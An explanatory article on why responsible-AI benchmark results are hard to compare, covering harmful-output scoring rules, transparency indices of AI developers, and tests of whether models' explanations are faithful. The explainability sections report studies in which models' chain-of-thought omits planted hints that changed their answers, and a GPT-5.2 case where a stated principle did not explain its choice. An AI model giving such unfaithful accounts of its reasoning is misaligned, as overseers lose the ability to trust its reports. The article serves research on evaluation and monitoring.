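# Benchmarks for the transparency, explainability and privacy of large language models, and why their results are hard to compare

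## What a responsible-AI benchmark is, and why benchmarks were called idiosyncratic

Responsible-AI benchmarks test whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are safe. Besides avoiding harmful answers, safety often includes how much the developer discloses, whether the model's explanations of its own output are true, and whether the model protects personal information. There are many of these benchmarks, and their results are hard to compare. A model can do well on one and badly on another with almost the same name.

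A large language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose internal numbers a developer adjusts by training it on text. It is trained to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a stretch of text, and it answers a question by repeating that prediction, adding one fragment at a time. Developers train it further to be useful in conversation and to decline some requests, and they usually deploy it inside a larger system with standing instructions, filters and tools. Nobody writes the answers in advance, and the same question can draw different answers because the software usually picks among the likely continuations partly at random. People therefore learn how a model behaves by giving it many inputs and examining the outputs.

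### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring the results. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) splits a safety benchmark into a prompt set and a scorer, which an experimenter can swap independently. The prompt set is the list of inputs, e.g. several hundred requests for help with fraud, harassment or malware. The model responds to each.

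The scorer is everything that turns a response into a score. It includes a judge, written instructions for the judge, a scale, and a threshold at which a response starts to count as unsafe. The instructions are often a rubric, which sets out what a response must contain to earn each mark. Khan and Hadfield-Menell, for example, set the threshold at 4 for HEx-PHI, a benchmark in their study that grades responses from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Finally, an aggregation rule combines the verdicts on individual responses into one number for the model. In tests of harmful answers, that number is often the unsafe rate, the share of responses that the scorer labels unsafe.

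People can judge the responses, but a single run may produce thousands of them, so evaluators now typically use a second language model, called the judge model. A school mathematics test doesn't need one because each question has a right answer that a simple program can check. Khan and Hadfield-Menell point out that unsafe responses, by contrast, often have no objective label, so the judge model has to infer harm from signs such as compliance with a malicious request or actionable detail. Building the scorer therefore requires deciding what counts as harm, and two competent teams can decide differently.

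Suppose a tester sends a model 100 requests for help with something harmful. The model refuses 60. It answers 25 with a general explanation, e.g. that thieves copy bank cards by attaching a device to the card reader, but gives no instructions for building one. It answers the other 15 with detail that a person could use. The same responses give an unsafe rate of 40% (25 + 15 out of 100) if any answer counts as unsafe, but 15% if only usable detail counts.

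A looser threshold can change the models' ranking as well as raise their figures. A second model might refuse 70 of the same requests, explain 5 in general terms and give usable detail on 25. It looks safer than the first model when any answer counts, but more dangerous when only usable detail counts. The two models tie if a general explanation gets half the weight of usable detail.

| What counts as unsafe | First model | Second model |
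|---|---|---|
| Any answer | 40% | 30% |
| Usable detail in full, general explanation by half | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| Usable detail only | 15% | 25% |

Each of these rules is reasonable for some purpose. Someone who worries about a stranger learning to commit a crime has reason to count only answers with usable detail, while a company that wants its model to avoid a subject altogether has reason to count any answer. But any of these figures could appear in a results table under the heading "unsafe", and a reader who didn't know the scoring rule couldn't tell which kind of figure it was.

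Some responsible-AI benchmarks don't send prompts to a model. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, for instance, scores companies on what they disclose, so its test items are questions about the developer. A scorer still has to decide how much disclosure is enough.

### Safety in the narrow and the broad sense

In the narrow sense, a model is safe when it does not produce harmful outputs, and the invented case above measures only that. The broad sense also includes transparency, explainability and privacy, all of which ZDNET's *Gen AI training costs soar yet risks are poorly measured* (2024) listed as parts of an AI program's safety.

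Institutions more often call the broad sense responsible AI. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) publishes an annual survey of the field, the AI Index. In the latest edition, the chapter *Responsible AI* (2026) uses the term for the practices and forms of governance meant to make AI systems "safe, fair, and beneficial" and to keep them working as their designers intended. HAI divides the subject into dimensions and groups these in layers. Privacy, transparency and explainability are in the layer on what AI systems should achieve, with fairness and factuality. Safety is a separate dimension, in a layer on controlling risk that also includes security and robustness. Another layer covers accountability and human oversight.

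In this framework, privacy means protecting people's confidentiality, anonymity, informed consent and control over their personal data, from collection through training to deployment and reuse. Prompting a model can expose some privacy failures, such as a leaked home address, but it can't show whether people agreed to have their data included in the training set.

Transparency, which Stanford HAI pairs with auditability, means telling people that an AI system is in use, what it is for and roughly how it works. It also means letting authorised parties inspect and verify how the developer built the system. Transparency depends on the developer's conduct, so a model could refuse every harmful request in a prompt set even if its developer disclosed nothing.

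Explainability is the ability to give an understandable rationale for an output that suits the context and includes the key factors behind the decision. HAI's example is a fraud-detection tool that shows investigators which features contributed most to an alert. A clear rationale can still misstate those factors, so a test of explainability has to check accuracy as well as clarity.

HAI's definition of safety covers more than harmful outputs. It includes specifying how a system normally behaves, analysing what happens outside those bounds, and managing risks to people's physical and mental well-being, the environment, political systems and human rights. HAI defines security as protection against cyber threats and misuse. The two categories overlap. HAI lists StrongREJECT, which tests whether models comply with forbidden requests, under security, while Khan and Hadfield-Menell study it as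 a safety benchmark.

The categories have also shifted between editions. Reuel (2024), in *Responsible AI*, the corresponding chapter of the 2024 Index, treated explainability as part of transparency, but the 2026 framework lists them separately. Reuel also wrote that a comprehensive definition of privacy is "difficult and context-dependent".

### The complaint of 2024

The word "idiosyncratic" comes from the same chapter, which Stanford published in April 2024. Reuel recorded which benchmarks each of five developers had reported results on for one flagship model. Nine of the benchmarks measured general ability, including MMLU (exam-style questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Five measured responsible AI. TruthfulQA tests whether a model's answers are truthful, RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen measure toxic output, and BOLD and BBQ measure bias. Axios' *Responsible AI's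 yardstick mess* (2024) named the three models with TruthfulQA results.

| Developer and model | General tests reported (of 9) | Responsible-AI tests reported (of 5) | TruthfulQA reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 6 | 2 | yes |
| Meta, Llama 2 | 9 | 3 | yes |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 | 4 | 2 | yes |
| Google, Gemini | 7 | 2 | no |
| Mistral AI, Mistral 7B | 9 | 0 | no |

The five developers reported 35 of the 45 possible results on general-ability tests, but 9 of the 25 on responsible-AI tests. Mistral AI had the widest gap, with results for all nine general tests and no responsible-AI tests. TruthfulQA had results from three developers and every other responsible-AI test had results from two at most, so none could be used to rank all five models.

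The table is out of date. Developers have long since replaced these models, and Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) already counted TruthfulQA among "earlier benchmarks". Of the five tests, only BBQ was still among those Stanford HAI tracked in 2026, though HAI says the gap between general and responsible-AI reporting "persists".

Even in 2024 the table was narrow. It recorded only what the five developers published, and all five mentioned further internal tests that followed no common standard. None of the table's five responsible-AI tests was designed to measure transparency, explainability or privacy, although the chapter counted all three as dimensions of responsible AI.

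Reuel said that testing models on different benchmarks complicates comparison because "individual benchmarks have unique and idiosyncratic natures". In context, the remark applies to all benchmarks, including general ones, and Reuel gave no examples. The chapter offers some possible reasons for the inconsistent reporting. Models may have saturated the older tests, meaning that they all score too high for the tests to separate them. Researchers also keep introducing new tests without clear standards for reporting. Or developers may be selectively publishing favourable results. Nestor Maslej, the editor of the Index, told Axios that some of it could be cherry-picking, but also that "we don't know why" standardisation is lacking. The table can't show which explanation is right, because a blank could mean either that a developer never ran the test or that it ran the test and disliked the result.

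### Choice, coverage and scoring

"Idiosyncratic" can mean that developers choose different tests, that the tests cover different things, or that tests of the same thing score it differently. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others.

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024), a study from outside Stanford, also called current evaluation practice "highly idiosyncratic". The researchers examined the release documents of 29 models from the top of a public leaderboard in July 2024. Developers reported quantitative safety results for 16 of them. Across all 29 models, developers used only 14 openly available safety datasets, 6 of which appeared just once. For 11 of the 16 models with safety results, developers relied at least partly on their own undisclosed data, so outsiders can't run the same tests on a competitor's model. An agreed list of public tests, which Reuel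 recommended, would make results much easier to compare.

Agreeing on a list of benchmarks does much less to improve coverage. If all five developers in the 2024 table had published TruthfulQA results, readers could have compared them only on truthfulness. Röttger and colleagues found TruthfulQA in eight of the releases, but noted that developers often present it as a measure of capability rather than safety. Of the 144 open datasets in their catalogue, 53 cover several aspects of safety at once, 33 cover social bias, 25 cover a single narrow hazard, and 23 cover a model's ethical or social values. The other 10 are a mixed group. The datasets range in size from 40 prompts to 21.5 million.

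A test suite runs several benchmarks and reports their results together, but someone still has to choose which benchmarks to include. The nine popular suites that Röttger and colleagues reviewed drew on 26 open safety datasets, 17 of which appeared in only one suite. Reuel, who criticized benchmarks as idiosyncratic, reported in the same text that a public leaderboard rated Claude 2.0 the safest model. The leaderboard averaged scores for bias, adversarial robustness, privacy, machine ethics and other measures, and a suite with different contents or weights might have put another model first.

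Benchmarks that test the same subject can still score it differently. Khan and Hadfield-Menell picked five benchmarks whose creators had all taken their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI providers, but the benchmarks' definitions of an unsafe response differ considerably. ForbiddenQuestions counts a response as unsafe if it provides some level of answer, while JailbreakBench requires specific harmful details. Those two rules are close to the ones that gave 40% and 15% in the invented case. HarmEval's judge looks for anything that raises an ethical concern, HEx-PHI's grades how far the response complies with a request that breaks policy, and StrongREJECT's combines non-refusal with how specific and convincing the answer is. Three of the benchmarks use GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and the other two use Llama-3-70B-Instruct and ChatGLM2-6B. When Khan and Hadfield-Menell recombined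 the benchmarks' parts, changing the scorer tended to move the unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did.

Two developers could therefore report on the same subject, even with the same prompts, and still publish figures that mean different things. Holding the scorer fixed avoids this problem, and *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators always to use the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders when they compare outputs. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. Evaluators may vary the prompts if they want to get each model's best performance. The guidance is mainly for capability tests, though, and does not cover refusal testing.

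## Transparency: scoring what developers disclose

Transparency benchmarks score what developers disclose about how they built and tested a model and how people use it. Developers may disclose the training data, computing power, risk test results and rules for users.

Explainability, by contrast, concerns the reasons for a particular output, which a complete list of the training data wouldn't reveal. Developer disclosure also differs from a model's honest output about itself, e.g. telling users that it is an AI. A company could document a chatbot in full and still instruct it to pose as a person. Some test suites nevertheless count this kind of honesty as transparency.

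### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

Researchers based mainly at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models have published three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses. Most of the models in the Index are language models, but Midjourney's model generates images.

The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores each company on 100 questions, called indicators, about the company and its flagship model. Thirty-four concern what went into the model, such as data, labour, computing power and energy. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release terms. The other 36 concern what happens afterwards, including who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules. Each indicator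 comes with notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good answer. A company gets one point for each indicator it satisfies, with no partial credit.

One indicator, for example, covers the name of the developer's crawler, the program that collects web pages for training, and how site owners can opt out. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* gives IBM the point for disclosing that its crawler is IBMCrawlerBot and that site owners can opt out through robots.txt, a standard file of instructions for crawlers. The next indicator covers which of the company's own products supplied user data for training. IBM earned that point by stating that it doesn't use customers' prompts from its watsonx platform to train its Granite models. A company that did train on its customers' prompts could earn the same point by naming the products they came from.

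The source of the evidence has changed. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, and in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports. In 2025 they contacted 23 companies, but only 7 agreed to write a report. The researchers wrote reports for 6 more companies that they considered too important to leave out, and used an AI agent to look for published information they had missed.

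Two researchers then independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company, including those that hadn't written a report, received its draft scores and could contest them or disclose more. On average, companies clarified or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.7 points, while AI21 Labs gained 19.

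Cooperation seems to matter a lot. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the other six averaged 25. Companies can disclose things that a researcher can't find, but those that refuse to write a report may also be more secretive in general. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a change log or downloadable weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 out of six, and the others averaged 3.5. This gap is much smaller than the overall one, which suggests that writing a report raises a company's score. The check is rough, though, because every company earned the points for a change log and terms of use.

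### The 2025 results

The average score was 40.69, which the paper's abstract gives as 40 and the project's website as 41.

| Company | 2024 score | 2025 score | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | company |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | researchers |
| Google | 47 | 41 | company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | company |
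| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | company |
| DeepSeek | not scored | 32 | researchers |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | company |
| Alibaba | not scored | 26 | researchers |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | researchers |
| Midjourney | not scored | 14 | researchers |
| xAI | not scored | 14 | researchers |

Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and its mix of languages and subjects. They earned 15% of the available points there on average, and eight of the thirteen earned none. The averages were also low for data on usage (25%), computing power (26%) and the model's impact (29%). They were much higher for acceptable-use policies (69%) and for protections offered to businesses that build on the model (75%). Several companies, including Google, Meta and xAI, did not disclose whether a user's request to delete data would also remove it from the training data.

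Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that companies may see their computing infrastructure as a competitive advantage. But IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing what went into its model, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none, so a company's own choices must matter too. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which have a reason to ask for documentation because they take on some of the model's risks when they build it into their own products.

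### Whether transparency really fell

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. The researchers announced the latest result under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025), and the *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) repeated that transparency had declined in 2025 after improving the year before. The three averages are weak evidence for that conclusion because the method changed each time.

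*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept the 100 indicators of 2023 but had companies submit reports for the first time. The average score rose by 21 points, and about two-thirds of that rise (14.2 points) came from information that companies had not published before this process. The public can now read these disclosures, but many companies made them because the researchers had started asking for them.

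Wan and colleagues name four possible causes of the fall: different indicators, different companies, different ways of reporting, and real changes in what companies disclosed about new flagship models. They don't estimate how much each contributed, but a partial estimate is possible from the published scores.

| Companies compared | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies scored in each year (14, then 13) | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
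| The nine scored in both years | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The seven of those that wrote their own report both times | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |

About 11 of the 17 points therefore come from the change in which companies the researchers scored. The five developers that dropped out after 2024 averaged about 63 that year, and the four newcomers averaged 21.5 in 2025. The last row leaves out Anthropic and Mistral, which wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Excluding them removes the effect of the missing reports but probably also some real decline, since Mistral's flagship model went from open weights in 2024 to closed weights in 2025.

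The small average changes also hide large gains and losses. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while the other seven companies all lost points. The median change was a loss of 6 points both for all nine companies and for those seven.

The rest of the fall reflects both real changes in disclosure and changes to the indicators. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and derived the other 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old ones. Many became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point by clearly describing several capabilities, even if the description was incomplete, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for in the later stages of training. A few became easier, for example by asking for the five largest data sources instead of all of them. To separate the effect of the new indicators, someone would have to score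 the 2025 disclosures against the 2024 indicators.

Some companies disclosed less than before, and specific examples show this more directly than the 17-point fall does. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens, or word fragments) but not in 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 and then stopped naming one. Meta reported the type and number of chips used to train its earlier model, but only the type for Llama 4.

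As of July 2026, the 2025 edition was the latest on the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the paper by Wan and colleagues in 2026, but it describes the same edition. The next edition should show whether regulation affects scores. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Wan and colleagues aligned their indicators with the official template for that summary, so they expect training data scores to rise.

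### An index that ranks the same models differently

Wan and colleagues use "transparency" to mean public access to information, and "openness" to mean public access to at least the model's weights. In December 2025, the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the Openness Index, which combines the two. It scores individual models, while the Transparency Index scores companies.

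The arithmetic is in Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology*. A model can earn up to 18 points, which the company then converts to a scale from 0 to 100:

- Availability is worth 6 points: 3 for access to the weights and 3 for a licence that permits commercial use with few conditions.
- Training data is worth 6 points: 3 for disclosing and sharing it and 3 for its licence. The score is an average over the data for the initial training and the data for later training.
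- Method is worth 6 points: 3 for technical disclosure and 3 for releasing the training code under a permissive licence.

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, earns 16 of the 18 points, giving it a score of 89, the highest on the leaderboard. It loses two points because people who reuse its training data must credit the source.

OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama 4 rank in opposite orders on the two indices. On the Transparency Index, OpenAI scored 35 for o3 and Meta scored 31 for Llama 4. On the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, o3 scores 6, or one point out of 18. Its detailed specification gives Llama 4 three points for open weights and one for its licence, so Llama 4 scores at least 22 before any credit for data or method. DeepSeek shows the same pattern, but across two different models. R1 scored 32 on the Transparency Index, just below o3, while V3.2 earns at least 5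 of the 18 openness points.

The indices give different results because they measure different things. Open weights are worth only 1 of 100 points on the Transparency Index, and OpenAI made up for keeping its weights closed by disclosing more about safety. It earned 7 of the 10 points for risks and mitigations (measures to reduce those risks), while Meta earned 1. Meta did better on basic facts about the model, earning 3 of 4 points while OpenAI earned none. The Openness Index has no component for risk tests or mitigations, so OpenAI's disclosures about them couldn't raise its score there.

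Someone who wants to run or rebuild a model has good reason to prefer the Openness Index, but it is close to useless for finding out what a company has disclosed about risks. The total score on the Transparency Index is not much better for that purpose, because 90 of its points come from other subjects.

### Disclosure after release

Both indices give a lot of weight to how developers build models. The *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), from the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, concentrates on what providers disclose about the effects of models already in use. The coalition reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports covering 13 organisations. It rated their progress since 2025 on four practices, scoring the leaders on each practice separately from the rest of the field.

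The leaders had made significant progress in sharing information about usage and moderate progress on the other three practices: researching effects on society, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback. The rest of the field had made moderate progress on research and feedback but only limited progress on reporting incidents and violations. This group's rating for usage information is unclear because the report's web page gives it as "limited" in one place and "moderate" in another.

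These ratings can't be added to the Transparency Index's series of scores because they describe change over a year. An organisation that disclosed almost nothing in 2025 could make significant progress and still disclose little. But both projects found information missing in the same areas. Partnership on AI found that the public has more information than ever about AI usage and possible effects on jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Providers report child sexual abuse material, for example, but the prevalence of other misuse is unknown.

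The same report warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly call for private disclosure. A company that gives its incident records to a regulator but not to the public may be easier to hold to account, but it would score little higher on an index of public disclosure.

### Whether disclosure is evidence of safety

IBM presented its score of 95 in the article *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* (IBM Research). If responsible AI includes transparency, a record transparency score partly supports that title. It is much weaker evidence that Granite is less likely than other models to cause harm.

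A company earns points for disclosing something, whatever the disclosure reveals, so its score doesn't measure how safe its model is. Suppose a developer tests its model before release and finds that it often gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent. If the developer publishes the results, prompts and code and releases the model anyway, it would earn the same points for evaluating risks and letting others reproduce the evaluation as it would if the model had refused every request. A small firm that published nothing about a harmless model that only sorts postal addresses would score close to zero.

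Withholding risk results isn't good evidence that a model is dangerous either. Wan and colleagues note that publishing these results could expose a company to lawsuits, so even a company with a fairly safe model may have a reason not to publish them.

Some disclosures may make a model more dangerous. Open weights earn points on both indices, but a developer can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it and may struggle to see how they use it. Google told the researchers that exact figures for computing power could help "bad actors" reconstruct its approach. It also said the figures would reveal trade secrets, so it's hard to tell how much of its reluctance is about safety. Artificial Analysis accepts that safety can be a reason to withhold information and does not treat any openness score as ideal.

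Wan and colleagues think that companies can often disclose enough without losing security. Their best example is the indicator for disclosing how a company protects its model's weights from theft. Eight of the 13 companies earned the point for it, including Google and Anthropic, which had both cited security as a reason for withholding other information. This shows that a cautious company can describe its security measures in general terms, but it doesn't settle whether such a company could also publish a training recipe.

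The better argument for disclosure is that outsiders need it to check what a developer claims about safety. If a developer reports that its model refused 98% of dangerous requests, outsiders need the prompts and the scorer to repeat the test. They also need to know whether the developer trained the model on those prompts, because such a model might refuse them but comply with similar ones.

This argument is stronger for some claims than for others. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), a study of evaluations by developers and third parties, found that third parties cover bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously than developers do. Anyone with access to a model can run such tests, even if the developer discloses little. But the study also found that only developers can report with authority on the sources of training data, the cost of a model and the labour behind content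 moderation. If a developer doesn't disclose these, outsiders can do little more than guess.

Few of the disclosures in the 2025 Index allow this kind of checking. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability evaluations, but only four published risk evaluations at release. Only IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk evaluation. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its capability tests.

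A high total score doesn't guarantee much disclosure about risk. Writer's total was about twice OpenAI's, 72 to 35, but on the ten indicators for risks and mitigations, Writer earned 4 points and OpenAI earned 7. Writer's lead came from other subjects, such as computing power, where it earned every point and OpenAI earned none. For a reader who wants to check safety claims, those ten indicators are a better starting point than the total.

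## Explainability: testing whether an explanation is true of the model

Explainability tests deal with the reasons for individual outputs, such as why a model approved one loan applicant and rejected another. It's easy to get a language model to give a reason, but hard to find out whether the reason is true.

The model usually writes the explanation itself, either as step-by-step reasoning before its answer (a chain of thought) or as a justification afterwards. It generates this text like any other output, so nothing guarantees that the explanation matches the calculation behind the answer. The alternative is feature attribution, in which a separate method scores each part of the input, such as a word or an applicant's income, by how much it contributed to the output.

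### Plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, faithful if it describes what produced the output, and useful if it helps people predict what the model will do with other inputs. An explanation can have one of these properties without the others.

Suppose a bank uses a language model to approve or refuse loans. The model bases its decisions only on the applicant's postcode, but always explains them with a sensible paragraph about income. These explanations are plausible, because a loan officer would also consider income, but unfaithful, because income had no effect on the decision.

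The explanations could still be useful. Suppose income and postcode point to the same decision for 90 of the next 100 applicants. An officer who believed the explanations and predicted each decision from income would be right about those 90 and wrong about the other 10, such as well-paid people in a postcode that the model rejects. A tester could therefore make the explanations look useful or useless by choosing different applicants.

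If the model had refused someone because of their postcode and gave that as its reason, its explanation would be faithful and would help the officer predict all 100 decisions. But many people would find it a terrible reason, so the explanation would score lower on a test in which people rated how reasonable it sounded.

### Planting a hint

Nobody knows in advance which hidden cue affects a real model's answer, so testers often plant one. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes an early version of this test from 2023, in which Turpin and colleagues suggested a wrong answer in the prompt or reordered the multiple-choice options. These changes could influence a model's answer without a matching change in its stated reasoning.

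Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, use a typical version:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again, but add a line claiming that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to C, which suggests that the hint affected the answer.
4. Have a judge model check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. If it doesn't, count the explanation as unfaithful.

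The test was run on three small models, with three sets of questions and three types of hint. In every combination, it labelled at least 80% of the explanations unfaithful.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) applied the test to reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. Later papers summarise its results differently. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time, but elsewhere applies that figure only to sycophantic hints, which invite the model to agree with someone. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) gives a range of 1–20% for reasoning models. A figure from this test is hard to interpret without knowing which models and hints it covers.

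The results also depend on the scorer. Young collected 10,276 cases in which 12 open-weight models had switched to a hinted answer, and scored each case in three ways.

| Scorer | All 12 models | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3.5-27B | OLMo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for set phrases | 74.4% | 91.6% | 97.5% | 66.5% |
| Phrase search, then three judge models | 82.6% | 94.8% | 98.9% | 71.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | 69.7% | 74.8% | 68.3% | 81.0% |

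Each percentage is the share of explanations that a scorer counted as faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models with the phrase search and three judges, but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

The scorers disagreed mainly because they measured different things. The phrase search counted any mention of the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning treated the hint as a reason for the answer. A model might note that a professor favours C, say it will solve the problem independently, and then arrive at C. That explanation mentions the hint but denies its influence. For sycophantic hints, the two methods gave rates of 97.3% and 53.9%.

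Zaman and Srivastava object that an incomplete explanation can still be true. To test this, they sampled many explanations for each question. With the professor hint, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts, but the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts hardly helped with the other types of hint. The 90% figure is unreliable because only 36% of the mentions their judge model reported were real, so false alarms could accumulate over 16 attempts. Sampling 16 explanations also doesn't help someone who reads only one.

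Their other experiment is more convincing. They took reasoning that a model had written after seeing the professor hint, but that didn't mention the hint, and attached it to the same question with the hint removed. This made the hinted answer more likely, so the reasoning did more than justify an answer the model had already chosen. It could still mislead a reader, who would see an argument for C without learning that the professor's opinion had prompted it.

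### Cutting or changing the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the model's reasoning instead of the question. If the model's answer depends on its reasoning, damaging the reasoning should often change the answer.

In one of their algebra problems, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning and let it continue. It calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%. The change in the answer is evidence that the model was using its reasoning.

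The researchers also cut the model's reasoning short, reworded it, or replaced it with rows of dots. The dots didn't improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning didn't seem to come from extra computing time. Rewording made little difference, so the benefit didn't seem to come from information hidden in the phrasing either. Each test was meant to rule out one way the reasoning could be unfaithful, and the researchers didn't present any of them as proof of faithfulness.

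The reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. This may be because the model didn't need to reason about the science questions. It scored 96% on the easiest set with or without reasoning, while reasoning raised its algebra score from 28% to 43%.

Testing an explanation by removing steps has a serious weakness, because a model may still reach its answer without a step even if the explanation describes its reasoning accurately. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) found evidence of this problem in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, which compared a measure based on removing steps with human judgements of faithfulness. Given one faithful and one unfaithful explanation, the measure scored the faithful one higher only about 35% of the time, compared with 50% expected by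 chance. A judge model scored the faithful one higher 77% of the time on the same explanations.

The human judgements are also an imperfect standard, because the annotators couldn't see what had produced the answers. Of the explanations they labelled unfaithful, 69% came with wrong answers, and assuming that wrong answers have unfaithful explanations would score about 70%. Angdembay and colleagues accept that the annotators probably knew which answers were wrong, so the labels may partly reflect plausibility. But the step-removal measure also gave backward results in a separate experiment with planted hints, where the labels didn't depend on human judgement.

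The reliability of these tests also varies between models. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) measured the tests' agreement with its human labels on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. On algebra problems, the test that adds mistakes scored 54 for Llama 3.1 8B but 10.7 for Qwen2.5 7B. If the test gave these two models different faithfulness scores, the reason could be that it works better on one of them.

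### Predicting the model from its explanation

Usefulness tests measure whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, in which the observer predicts the output for the input the explanation is about, from counterfactual simulation, in which the observer predicts the output for a changed input. Observers can be people or other models, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both.

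Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a large counterfactual test. In one task, a model reads a description of a patient, predicts whether the patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model sees the description and the answer, and predicts what the first model will conclude about a similar patient. It then predicts again with the explanation. The researchers calculate how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivers:

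(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raised accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, it would deliver 9 of the 30 points available, or 30%.

The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped the five predictor models, delivering between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement and raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. But about 5–15% of each model's explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong.

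GPT-5.2 gave one such explanation in a dilemma about a car. Going straight would kill four men, and swerving would kill four women. The model chose to go straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The swap showed, without a planted hint, that the stated principle couldn't fully explain the choice.

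Mayne and colleagues treat predictive value as a measure of faithfulness, but the loan model shows why the two can differ. They took their new cases from real datasets, partly because invented patients can be medically impossible. In real data, however, a hidden cue and a stated reason may change together, as postcode and income do, so an unfaithful explanation can still predict well. Their best defence is that the original model's own explanations helped prediction more than other models' explanations of the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that self-explanations contain some information specific to the model, beyond reasons that would sound sensible from anyone.

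They also argue that hint tests will stop working as models improve, because hints won't change better models' answers. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which says the company lacked "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". But Young's 10,276 cases come from early 2026, so hints could still change the answers of many open-weight models then.

### When feature attributions disagree

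Feature attributions don't rely on the model's own explanation, but different methods often give different results. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compares six popular methods on four datasets. Of the 25 data scientists interviewed for the paper, 21 had encountered disagreements between methods in their work.

One of their measures, rank agreement, is the share of the most important features that two methods put in the same position. Suppose one method ranks an applicant's features as income, debt, age, and another ranks them as income, age, debt. Both pick the same three features, but only income is in the same position, so the rank agreement is one third. On a model that sorted news articles by topic, the researchers compared the top 11 words and found a rank agreement below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On images, two of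 the methods had a rank agreement of 0.85. The study didn't test large language models, so attribution methods may disagree more or less when applied to chatbots.

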